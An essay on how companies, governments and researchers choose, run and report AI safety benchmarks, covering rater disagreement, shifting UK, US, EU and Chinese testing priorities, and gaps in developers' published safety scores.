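# How institutional politics shapes which AI safety benchmarks get adopted

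## What it means to adopt an AI safety benchmark, and who decides

An AI safety benchmark is a standard test made up of a fixed set of tasks or prompts and a rule for scoring a model's responses. It measures harmful behaviour, resistance to misuse, or capabilities that could cause serious harm. Benchmarks are one kind of evaluation, which means any systematic test of a model. Other kinds include red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help than with, for example, an internet search.

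Anyone can write a benchmark, and *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 on safety alone. A benchmark starts to matter when it is adopted, which means that people other than its creators use it, whether in a company's private tests or to meet a legal requirement. Companies, governments, buyers and researchers each control part of this process, and most of them have something to gain or lose from the result.

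### The parts of a safety benchmark

A benchmark has items and a scoring rule, and readers need a reference score to judge the result. An invented example of an item is the prompt "My neighbour's dog barks all night. Which garden products would stop it for good without anyone noticing?" Under the scoring rule, a response is unsafe if it names a poison or a dose, and safe if the model declines or suggests a lawful remedy. If the benchmark has 200 items of this kind and a model gives 12 unsafe responses, its score is 6% unsafe. The reference score might be the 9% of the developer's previous model, the result of human experts on the same questions, or a limit set by a regulator.

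Now suppose the model refuses to help and warns that slug pellets are poisonous to dogs. The response fails because it names a poison, although many people would call it responsible. Two human judges could easily label it differently, and the degree to which judges agree is called inter-rater reliability. In large tests, another language model usually does the grading, using a written rubric that defines each score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from the government AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check these grades against human judgement on a representative sample.

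Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed rely on pass/fail rates, which count a careless hint the same as a full set of instructions. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

### The steps of adoption

| Step | Who controls it | What a score can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The benchmark's authors and their funders | Whether other researchers take up the test |
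| Internal use | The developer | Which version of a model to release, and when |
| Report in a system card | The developer | Reputation and customers' choices |
| Government testing | A public institute or security agency | Official verdicts, and early access for officials |
| Requirement in a contract or law | Buyers, legislatures and regulators | A sale, a legal classification or entry to a market |

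Benchmarks do not always pass through these steps in order, and most never reach the last.

Benchmark authors decide what to publish, and few of them work for governments. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) traced who wrote 231 benchmarks and found that 43.9% of authors were in industry, 39.0% in academia, 10.1% in non-profit organisations and 0.4% in government. The sample covers benchmarks of every kind, and safety benchmarks may have a different mix, but the figures suggest that officials mostly choose among tests that other people wrote. Convenience also affects which tests they choose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells new evaluators to start with a survey of public benchmarks, and points out that two software packages, Inspect and Moonshot, come with many of them already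 installed. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed Inspect and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation developed Moonshot, so public bodies have some influence over which tests are easiest to run.

Developers, the companies and laboratories that train and release models, decide which benchmarks to use internally and which results to report publicly. A developer can run any benchmark in private and use the score to choose between versions of a model, or to hold a release back for more safety training. It then decides which results to put in the system card, the document it publishes with a model to report the model's tests and known risks. Baack and colleagues regard the benchmarks that developers highlight as a curated subset of those they run, and found that developers seldom highlight the same ones. Their data comes from launch announcements in 2025 and leaves out system cards, so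 it is only indirect evidence about safety reporting.

Government testing takes several forms, some much more open than others. In the *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, developers volunteer their models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards. NIST runs the models on private data and posts the scores, with a warning that a score is not an endorsement. The first tasks concern scientific data and video, not safety.

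The safety benchmark DualChem reached the government step before anyone else had adopted it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale AI, a company that builds tests and data for AI, developed the benchmark's 600 chemistry questions with NIST's AI testing centre. The centre took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. The questions are "dual-use", meaning the same answer could help a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Scale ran about 30 models and reported that they answered roughly half the questions correctly, with the best at about 67%. Models mostly answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government had picked chemistry as the subject.

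Officials have kept more control over tests of AI models' cyberattack skills. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they release them to selected "trusted partners". The Federation objects that no outside body could catch an error, and proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments. It is also concerned about secrecy outside classified work. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House announced the final version of a voluntary testing framework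 on August 3, 2026 without disclosing the document or the metrics.

Laws tend to require benchmarks in general and leave the choice of a particular one to somebody else. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists the provisions of the EU's AI Act that depend on benchmarks. For high-risk systems, benchmarks help show that a product meets the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For general-purpose models, they help establish which ones pose a "systemic risk" and so face heavier duties. The EU's Code of Practice for such models requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but a developer or regulator still has to pick a test that meets those criteria.

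Buyers can write a benchmark into a contract without waiting for a law. Public purchasing is one of the oldest uses of benchmarks. By 1976 the US government was running standard test programs to compare the computers vendors offered it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft voluntary guidance that opened for comment in January 2026, includes procurement among the decisions that better testing should inform.

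### The parties and their stakes

Developers have the most direct stake because they own the models and control access to them. Government institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI test models and publish methods, while security agencies such as the National Security Agency work largely in secret. Standards consortia such as MLCommons bring companies and researchers together to agree on common tests. Academics build benchmarks for research and gain citations when others use them. Commercial evaluators such as Scale AI design and run tests for a fee, and non-profit evaluators such as METR, which studies how far models can act on their own, do similar work without shareholders. Buyers want a score that predicts how a model will behave in their own offices. Civil society groups mostly try to influence the rules. In a *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026),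 a coalition of civil rights organisations welcomed NIST's draft and urged the agency to strengthen and expand it.

Evaluation is first-party when a developer tests its own model and third-party when anyone else tests it. A third-party evaluator is not necessarily independent, because it may need the developer's money or permission to do the work.

According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), the winners of benchmark contests gain praise, downloads, citations and public trust. On safety benchmarks, a developer wants a high score for refusing dangerous requests, but a high score for hacking ability may bring an official request for early access or a stricter legal classification. The same company can therefore have good reason to publicise one safety benchmark and hope that another stays obscure. Such an interest is easy to document, but showing that it drove a decision requires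 further evidence, such as internal messages, funding agreements or a change of test after a bad result.

### Why the choice of test is political

Measurement alone cannot settle what "safe" means. Yu and colleagues compare OpenAI's GPT-5 with GPT-2. GPT-5 knows more and writes more coherently, so an ordinary benchmark ranks it higher. A safety assessor might rank it lower because, unlike GPT-2, it could help someone design a weapon. Weighing that danger against the value of a better chemistry tutor is a matter of judgement, as is deciding which dangers to test for. Of the benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% tested only for risks that their creators had defined in advance.

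Money and access narrow the choice further. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Evaluators with little money turn to automated tests, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation favours what a machine can easily score over what the evaluator wanted to know. A cheap test of whether a model refuses a fixed list of prompts can spread for this reason alone, even if no one intends to hide anything.

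### Benchmarks as social institutions

The idea that benchmarks are social institutions as well as measuring instruments is older than most current safety tests. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) define a benchmark as data and a metric that a community of researchers has taken up as a shared basis for comparison, so a dataset becomes a benchmark only through adoption. In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) explain how informally this can happen. A team tests its model on whatever dataset is at hand, its paper attracts attention, and later teams must use the same data to claim an improvement.

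Their earliest case dates from the 1960s. Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. When other laboratories wanted copies, Highleyman mailed them for the cost of reproduction and postage. He warned that the data was an incomplete and temporary standard, but the field came to treat it as the standard. The shared data exposed weaknesses in existing methods. One with a reported accuracy of 78.4% scored 19.6% when Highleyman and Kamentsky repeated it on their own set.

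The US government made the practice official in 1986, when Charles Wayne, a manager at the military research agency DARPA, introduced the Common Task Framework, which helped revive funding for AI after a decade of distrust. Researchers worked towards the same goals on the same data, and NIST scored them as a neutral party, so funders no longer had to take an engineer's word for progress. Some researchers resented the loss of freedom, and one compared it to "being in first grade again". Companies later set tasks too. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in its film recommendations. It paid the prize in 2009 but never used the winning system because it was too complicated to be worth the engineering.

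Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset is neutral, and their best evidence is how authors choose the contents. The creators of GLUE, an influential language benchmark, started with 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues, then cut the list partly for reasons such as licensing and file formats. In ImageNet, the benchmark behind much of modern computer vision, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Sponsors have also shaped research. NIST spent more than $6.5 million between 1993 and 1998 on a face-recognition challenge to draw researchers to a technology the Department of Defense wanted.

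*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and credits ImageNet with supporting real improvement for nearly a decade under heavy competition. Evidently, a biased or haphazard test can still rank methods usefully. ImageNet's success is less reassuring for safety benchmarks, though, because people mostly agree on whether a photograph shows a dog but often disagree on whether an answer is dangerous.

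### Protecting a score

When a score can win customers or keep regulators away, people have reason to raise it by any available means. The simplest is contamination, where a model's training data includes benchmark questions or answers that the model can memorise and repeat. Contamination can also happen by accident. Orr and Kang mention a widely used training dataset that turned out to contain test examples from the GLUE benchmark.

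The usual way to prevent training on test questions is a held-out test, whose questions the evaluator keeps private. Netflix used one for its prize, and Fenkell gave the same reason for withholding the DualChem questions. But outsiders cannot check private questions for errors or bias, so they must trust whoever holds them. This problem is most severe when a benchmark is classified.

Evaluators can also cheat, or fool themselves, by trying several tests and reporting the one they like. Pre-commitment prevents this by fixing the tests and scoring rules before anyone sees a result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls it preregistration and recommends that evaluators write, review and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before they begin work on the model. It also advises them to set aside some of the questions, typically 20% to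 30%, and not look at them while adjusting prompts and settings. An evaluator who follows all of this advice still has to decide which dangers to test for.

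## Disagreement over what a safety test should cover

At every stage of making a benchmark, people disagree about which dangers to test for. Raters disagree on whether the same answer is harmful. Researchers disagree on whether discrimination deserves as much attention as weapons, and governments give their testing institutes different lists of dangers. These disputes affect each other, because an official list eventually becomes a set of questions that raters have to label.

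### Raters who label the same answer differently

*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had built safety benchmarks in universities or companies. One of them, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm within their own field. To reach acceptable agreement, he trained his expert raters, held group discussions with them and had them label the material in several rounds. This is one person's account and includes no agreement figure, so it shows that the problem exists but not how large it is.

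Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress, had a language model grade the answers, and compared 30 of its grades with an expert's. The grades matched exactly in 77% of cases. Most of the mismatches occurred where the expert inferred an unstated meaning.

The five interviewees disagreed about what low agreement among raters means. One, with more than ten years' experience, saw it as a defect to repair and called reliability "a necessary but not sufficient condition for validity". If different raters would have produced different labels, the score partly measures who did the labeling. He had found the problem even in popular image-classification benchmarks, where the right answer is much easier to establish. Another said a good safety benchmark would cover the whole range of views without forcing raters to settle on one, since the stereotypes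 that matter may differ between Western countries and elsewhere.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three reasons why raters disagree about safety. In an "operational failure", a rater makes a mistake, such as marking a safe answer as unsafe because the question was unsafe. In "policy ambiguity", the written rules do not settle the case, for example when a model declines to answer but explains how to search for the answer. In "value pluralism", raters hold different views, for example about sexual content. Benchmark developers can retrain careless raters and rewrite unclear rules, but when values differ, they can only pick a side or report the split. The raters in the paper's examples are language models, so the examples illustrate the categories but do not show how common each one is among people.

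The paper measures disagreement among raters with binary entropy. If *p* is the share of raters who call an answer safe, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the raters divide evenly. A two-to-one split among three raters gives an entropy of about 0.92, close to the maximum, even though one rater's lapse of attention could have caused it.

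Splits of this kind are common because using three raters per item is cheap and popular. The usual remedy is to keep the majority's label and discard the other vote. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines the effect in HateXplain, a collection of social media posts with three raters each. Its results suggest that this practice makes models overconfident on the posts where confidence is least justified. The paper only hypothesizes that the same is true of safety benchmarks, since its evidence covers only the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts, in one dataset and one family of models. It also acknowledges that three raters are too few to tell a real difference of values from a misreading.

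*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger panel of 100 people, recruited online, who each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. To create the prompts, the researchers took 5,692 from an existing safety benchmark, AIR-Bench 2024, and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to plainly harmful. They then selected 150, mostly from the middle of the range. Raters disagreed most about prompts of medium to high harm. One of these asked which objects academic papers most often record in cases of self-harm, a question that a nurse or a person in danger might ask.

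Features of the prompts, such as a link to crime or harm to children, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' own traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to combine. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. The small share explained by traits is weak evidence that it hardly matters who does the labelling, because, as Li, Mire and colleagues point out, most of the variation lies between prompts, which limits how much traits can explain in their design. They also chose prompts that people were likely to dispute, so the study cannot show how much disagreement an ordinary benchmark contains.

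Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 198 of them (94%) included some acknowledgement of uncertainty, typically a disclaimer. Li, Tang and colleagues cite this figure as uncertainty about labels, but it also includes uncertainty from unstable model outputs and sampling error. Benchmark authors who go beyond a disclaimer mostly rely on votes among raters or measures of agreement. According to Li, Tang and colleagues, they often set a minimum level of agreement and drop the items that fall below it. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes the most disputed requests, where a model's behaviour is hardest to judge.

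### Social harms and catastrophic risks

Researchers who study discrimination, privacy and abusive language have long tested AI models for harms that already affect people. Others concentrate on catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or that escapes human control. Both groups call their subject safety. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) quotes company statements from 2025 that show how widely the word's meaning varies. OpenAI listed child safety, privacy, bias and election misinformation among its areas of safety work, while Anthropic wrote of the "continued existence of humankind".

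Eriksson and colleagues cite research that links the growth of safety benchmarks to longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority, and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. This link helps explain why some researchers give so much weight to extreme risks, but it has no bearing on whether those risks are real.

Much of the argument turns on how to combine frequency with severity. Yu and colleagues propose that evaluators multiply a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

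calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

In an example from Yu and colleagues, Anthropic's older model Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of prompts that sought hateful or toxic content. Such requests made up about 0.14% of a large sample of real conversations. Multiplying that share by the 4.9% of prompts the model did not refuse gives roughly 7 harmful answers per 100,000 requests. By this measure, everyday harms matter far more than requests for help with a pathogen, which hardly ever appear in real conversations. The ranking reverses when severity is included, if one successful pathogen request could kill thousands of people. Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to include severity too, but there is no agreed figure for the severity of a catastrophe that has not happened, so the calculation cannot settle the dispute by itself.

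Ordinary people's judgements do not settle what a safety test should cover either. In *PluriHarms*, raters scored prompts about immediate physical danger as more harmful than prompts about psychological or social harm. They judged prompts one at a time, which is a different task from deciding how a public institute should spend its budget.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out four areas for early evaluations: "dual-use" capabilities such as help with weapons or cybercrime, societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Biased outputs were part of this original remit, but as one item under societal impacts, alongside others such as systemic discrimination, privacy harms and manipulation.

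On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on fraud, child sexual abuse images and other crimes. In it, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. LBC reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned" about the loss of attention to bias.

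The research agenda that followed makes it possible to check these statements. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) dates to 6 May 2025, names six areas of risk:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- human influence

The institute kept weapons, cyberattack and loss of control from its 2023 list and moved manipulation to "human influence". It dropped bias and discrimination as named subjects and gave crime its own heading. Kyle's statement was therefore true of most of the programme but not of bias. Hogarth's was hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which put both safety and security within the institute's scope. Because the 2023 list was a plan, the comparison cannot show how many bias tests the institute had run before it dropped the subject.

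In July 2026 the prime minister moved the institute into the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the civil service, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute still officially describes its mission as a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

The United States changed course in June 2025, four months after Britain, when the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess AI systems from rival countries for hidden functions and "malign foreign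 influence". The statement does not mention bias or discrimination.

NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, still works on bias through a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that advises on measurement. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST removed the word "safety" from the consortium's name in 2026 and reorganised its work into six task groups, including one on the bias and limitations of generative tools and another on chemical and biological security.

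The two governments also treated freedom of speech differently. Britain told its institute not to address it. Abdu and Jacobs note that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made protecting free speech a reason to evaluate models, which led towards tests of political neutrality.

### Contested values as "ground truth"

A list of priorities is often easier to dispute than a published score. Branford and Kraft describe how benchmark labels use the term "ground truth", which suits questions with a factual answer, for judgements about what is offensive or dangerous. People who adopt a benchmark then inherit those judgements and seldom question them.

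Their main example is RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that tests whether a model produces hateful or abusive text. It relies on Perspective API, an automatic tool that scores how toxic a passage is. Researchers have documented biases in the tool, yet it became the accepted standard for toxicity and evaluators built it into larger test suites. The company that runs it now plans to shut it down, so much of the field could lose its definition of toxicity for reasons unrelated to safety.

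Vague definitions make disagreement over what a safety test should cover more likely. Blodgett and colleagues, whose work Eriksson and colleagues review, examined four benchmarks for bias in language models and found that terms such as "stereotype" lacked a clear definition. Yu and colleagues found that only 79 of their 210 safety benchmarks, or 38%, explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. The definitions and measures in the rest may be sensible, but users have no outside reference to check them against.

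Labels also become outdated. One of the five benchmark builders whom Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which older tests of harmful content would not have covered. Only one of the five updated his benchmark regularly. The others had not revised theirs since publication and had no plans to, mainly because of the cost and lack of reward.

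Abdu and Jacobs argue that companies and officials describe AI evaluations in the language of technical standards. Under the NIST definition they use, a standard is an agreed way of doing something that subject experts develop and a recognised body usually approves. They argue that many AI evaluations lack both the agreement and the subject experts. As a result, they say, decisions about privacy or civil rights pass from specialists in those fields to AI specialists without anyone openly deciding that they should. Their evidence is the wording of policy documents and company statements, which supports the claim about language better than the claim that the language changed who decides.

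Defenders of shared tests can accept much of this and still ask what would replace those tests. In 2023 DSIT noted that developers' own safety research had "no common standard in quality or consistency", that most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies, and that outsiders could not verify the results. Without a shared benchmark, somebody still decides what counts as harmful, but in private. Even Branford and Kraft concede that no better alternative exists so far.

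Li, Tang and colleagues favour tests that evaluators keep adapting to where people use a model, because such tests can reflect local norms. Companies that already do this rarely share their tests, so buyers cannot use them to compare models. A public benchmark allows that comparison but is somewhat less accurate for each local setting.

Benchmark authors could reduce the loss by publishing the spread of ratings alongside the majority label, as *PluriHarms* does, and by stating whose values the labels reflect, as Yu and colleagues recommend. Measuring the spread would be expensive, since a panel of 100 people for each of the 5,692 original AIR-Bench prompts would mean 569,200 ratings, compared with 17,076 for the usual three raters. An official who must approve or reject a product would still have to choose a cut-off within the spread, which is another value judgement.

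### What governments ask developers to test

The EU, China and the United States have written different answers into their policies, with very different legal force.

| Jurisdiction | Main subjects of testing | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Systemic risks of general-purpose models; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems | Binding law, with a voluntary code as one way to comply |
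| China | Content of a public service's answers, including discrimination and forbidden political content | Binding assessment, with a formally voluntary standard that officials use |
| United States | Cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons; foreign influence through rival countries' models | Voluntary agreements |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them by standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming. Eriksson and colleagues note that the Act expects two advisory bodies, the European AI Board and a scientific panel, to help develop benchmarks.

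The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in final form in July 2025, is more specific. Developers that sign its safety chapter must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These are close to the British institute's priorities after 2025. A developer that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Under the Act's timetable, the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers followed a year later.

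The Act deals with bias more explicitly in its separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which require developers to examine their data for bias. European standards bodies were supposed to turn this and the Act's other high-risk duties into detailed technical requirements, known as harmonised standards, that companies could follow to show compliance, but the work ran late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The deadline would move from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as job-screening software, and from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

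China made testing compulsory earlier, requiring security assessments from August 2023 for generative AI services that are open to the public and able to influence public opinion. A 2024 technical document came close to setting a benchmark for these assessments. It listed 31 risks in five groups, including political content that Chinese law forbids, violations of commercial rules, infringement of other people's rights, and discrimination, which Britain's institute dropped. Developers had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, have human reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but officials use it when deciding whether to register a service.

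The American arrangements depend on cooperation. The Commerce Department told CAISI to reach voluntary agreements with developers and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that when the White House presented the order and the accord in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

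According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings. The government can still restrict AI models, as the Commerce Department did in 2026 when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision. An American developer can therefore face severe restrictions without failing any published test.

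### One answer under three official lists

Suppose a user types, "Write a leaflet asking my neighbours to oppose the asylum hostel planned for our street." The model writes a fluent leaflet that claims, without evidence, that crime always rises near such hostels. Some readers would see ordinary local politics with one careless claim, and others would see prejudice against refugees. The British list of 2023, the British agenda of 2025 and CAISI's remit of 2025 set priorities but have no rules for scoring such a case, so the grades that follow are interpretations of their wording.

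In DSIT's 2023 list, the leaflet belongs under societal impacts. That heading covers biased outputs as well as manipulation and persuasion, so an evaluator could mark the answer as harmful for either reason.

The leaflet fits only one category in the 2025 agenda, "human influence", which covers the use of AI to manipulate, persuade or deceive people. An evaluator would ask whether the invented claim misleads the neighbours. If the model left out the claim and called the refugees dirty instead, the 2023 list would still cover the answer as biased, but the 2025 agenda would have no obvious place for it.

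The scoring rule could also change the result. For its tests of criminal misuse, the AI Security Institute had a language model grade each response as "Substantial, Unsubstantial, or Refusal". The published sample question asks how to embezzle money without being caught. A leaflet opposing a hostel would not belong in that test, because opposing a hostel is legal. If an evaluator used the scale anyway, a truthful leaflet and a false one would both count as substantial, because the scale measures how much help the model gave.

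Under its 2025 remit, CAISI would not grade the leaflet if an American model wrote it, because the leaflet involves no cyberattack, pathogen or chemical weapon. If a Chinese company had trained the model, an evaluator could record the same text as possible evidence of malign foreign influence.

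## Why developers report some safety benchmarks and not others

Developers choose which safety scores to publish. Anyone can count the benchmarks they leave out, but it is much harder to establish why.

### What developers publish

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, includes a table showing whether developers have reported scores for seven leading models on nine benchmarks of "responsible AI", its term for safety, fairness and related qualities. The benchmarks include BBQ, which tests for social bias; HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests; Cybench, which tests hacking skill; and WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for making weapons. A second table does the same for nine capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming.

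| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

Part of the gap comes from which benchmarks each table lists. The capability table lists tests that developers already treat as a shared standard. The responsible-AI table includes at least one test, MakeMePay, that comes from OpenAI's own collection and that rivals have little reason to run. Grok 4.1 has no ticks in either table, so its missing results are not specific to safety.

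Stanford HAI also cautions that an empty cell does not mean a developer ignores the subject, since developers run internal evaluations, red-teaming and alignment tests. They seldom disclose this work in a form that lets outsiders compare models. Some subjects are hard to reduce to a common score, because a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. This is a weaker reason for not reporting refusals of harmful requests, which the Index considers easier to measure consistently, yet developers still vary widely in whether and how they report them.

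The models in the tables date from 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors. The exact counts may therefore be out of date, but the Index had already described the same gap in its 2024 and 2025 editions. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose in general, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025.

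*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' accounts of their chemical and biological tests with a reporting checklist called STREAM and found that the accounts varied considerably. Developers tended to omit example questions, which outsiders need to connect a score on a private test with a real threat. The paper suggests that developers either had not thought of including them or had a practical reason not to.

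### Reporting on social harms

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) examined 186 reports that developers had published with a model and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. It graded them on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject it did not mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it.

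Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64, partly because of how the researchers chose and graded them. They found outside studies by searching for each of the seven subjects by name, so nearly every study covered its subject in some depth. But they graded each developer's report on all seven subjects. The averages are therefore a better guide to where readers can find detail than to how much effort each side makes.

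The changes over time are stronger evidence, because they compare developers with their own past. Meta reported bias in detail for its early models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely in its most recent release. Reporting by Google and Anthropic changed in a similar way. Environmental reporting fell furthest, from an average of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Bias reporting fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025 but recovered to 1.09 the next quarter, so its decline is less certain. Each quarterly average covers only four to 22 models.

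Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One company employee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The employee also said that bias was not a priority and that the company downplayed it because of the political climate. Another interviewee said companies reported nothing on the environment because they did not want to look bad. Sensitive content was the most consistently reported subject, and an interviewee explained that corporate customers worry much more about the embarrassment of a toxic answer than about bias.

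People inside the industry described why companies keep quiet, which is unusually direct evidence of motive. But it comes from ten people, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out smaller organisations and much of the world. Other interviewees blamed a shortage of staff and the lack of good tests. Reuel and colleagues accept that explanation for privacy and the treatment of data workers, where reliable methods do not exist. They reject it for environmental impact, because developers used to report it. The study did not cover biological weapons and similar dangers, so it cannot explain gaps in reporting on them.

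How open a company looks also depends on which comparison a reader consults. Google had the highest average in the study's sample of 16 developers, at 1.30, and Anthropic had 0.51. Stanford HAI's responsible-AI table reverses the order, with three ticks for Claude Opus 4.5 and none for Gemini 3. The study covers several years of models and the table only one model per company, but either company could cite the comparison that favors it.

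### What developers use in private

A developer may also have no score to publish because it does not trust the test. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five benchmark builders, and those in industry said their companies based real decisions on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, not published benchmarks. One builder thought that companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign", which lets them declare a product acceptable. Another worried that the scores give developers a false sense of safety. A third had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but never found out whether any developer used it.

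A sample of five people, recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, cannot show how common this is. But Li, Tang and colleagues cite a larger interview study by Hardy and colleagues, in which people who use benchmarks at work often considered them insufficient for making decisions.

Some evidence supports this distrust. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to look for flaws in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major flaw, such as an ambiguous question or a faulty scoring rule, in 42.2% of the safety and alignment tasks, the highest rate of nine subject areas. The rate for mathematics was 13.2%. The agent also makes mistakes. On three sets of science and programming tasks where people had already listed the flaws, only 41% to 58% of its findings exactly matched an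 item on the list, although at least one of the lists was incomplete. The 42.2% is therefore a rough figure, but a rate anywhere near it would give an honest developer good reason not to use a test. OpenAI has already stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, citing tasks with unreliable grading.

### The theory of voluntary disclosure

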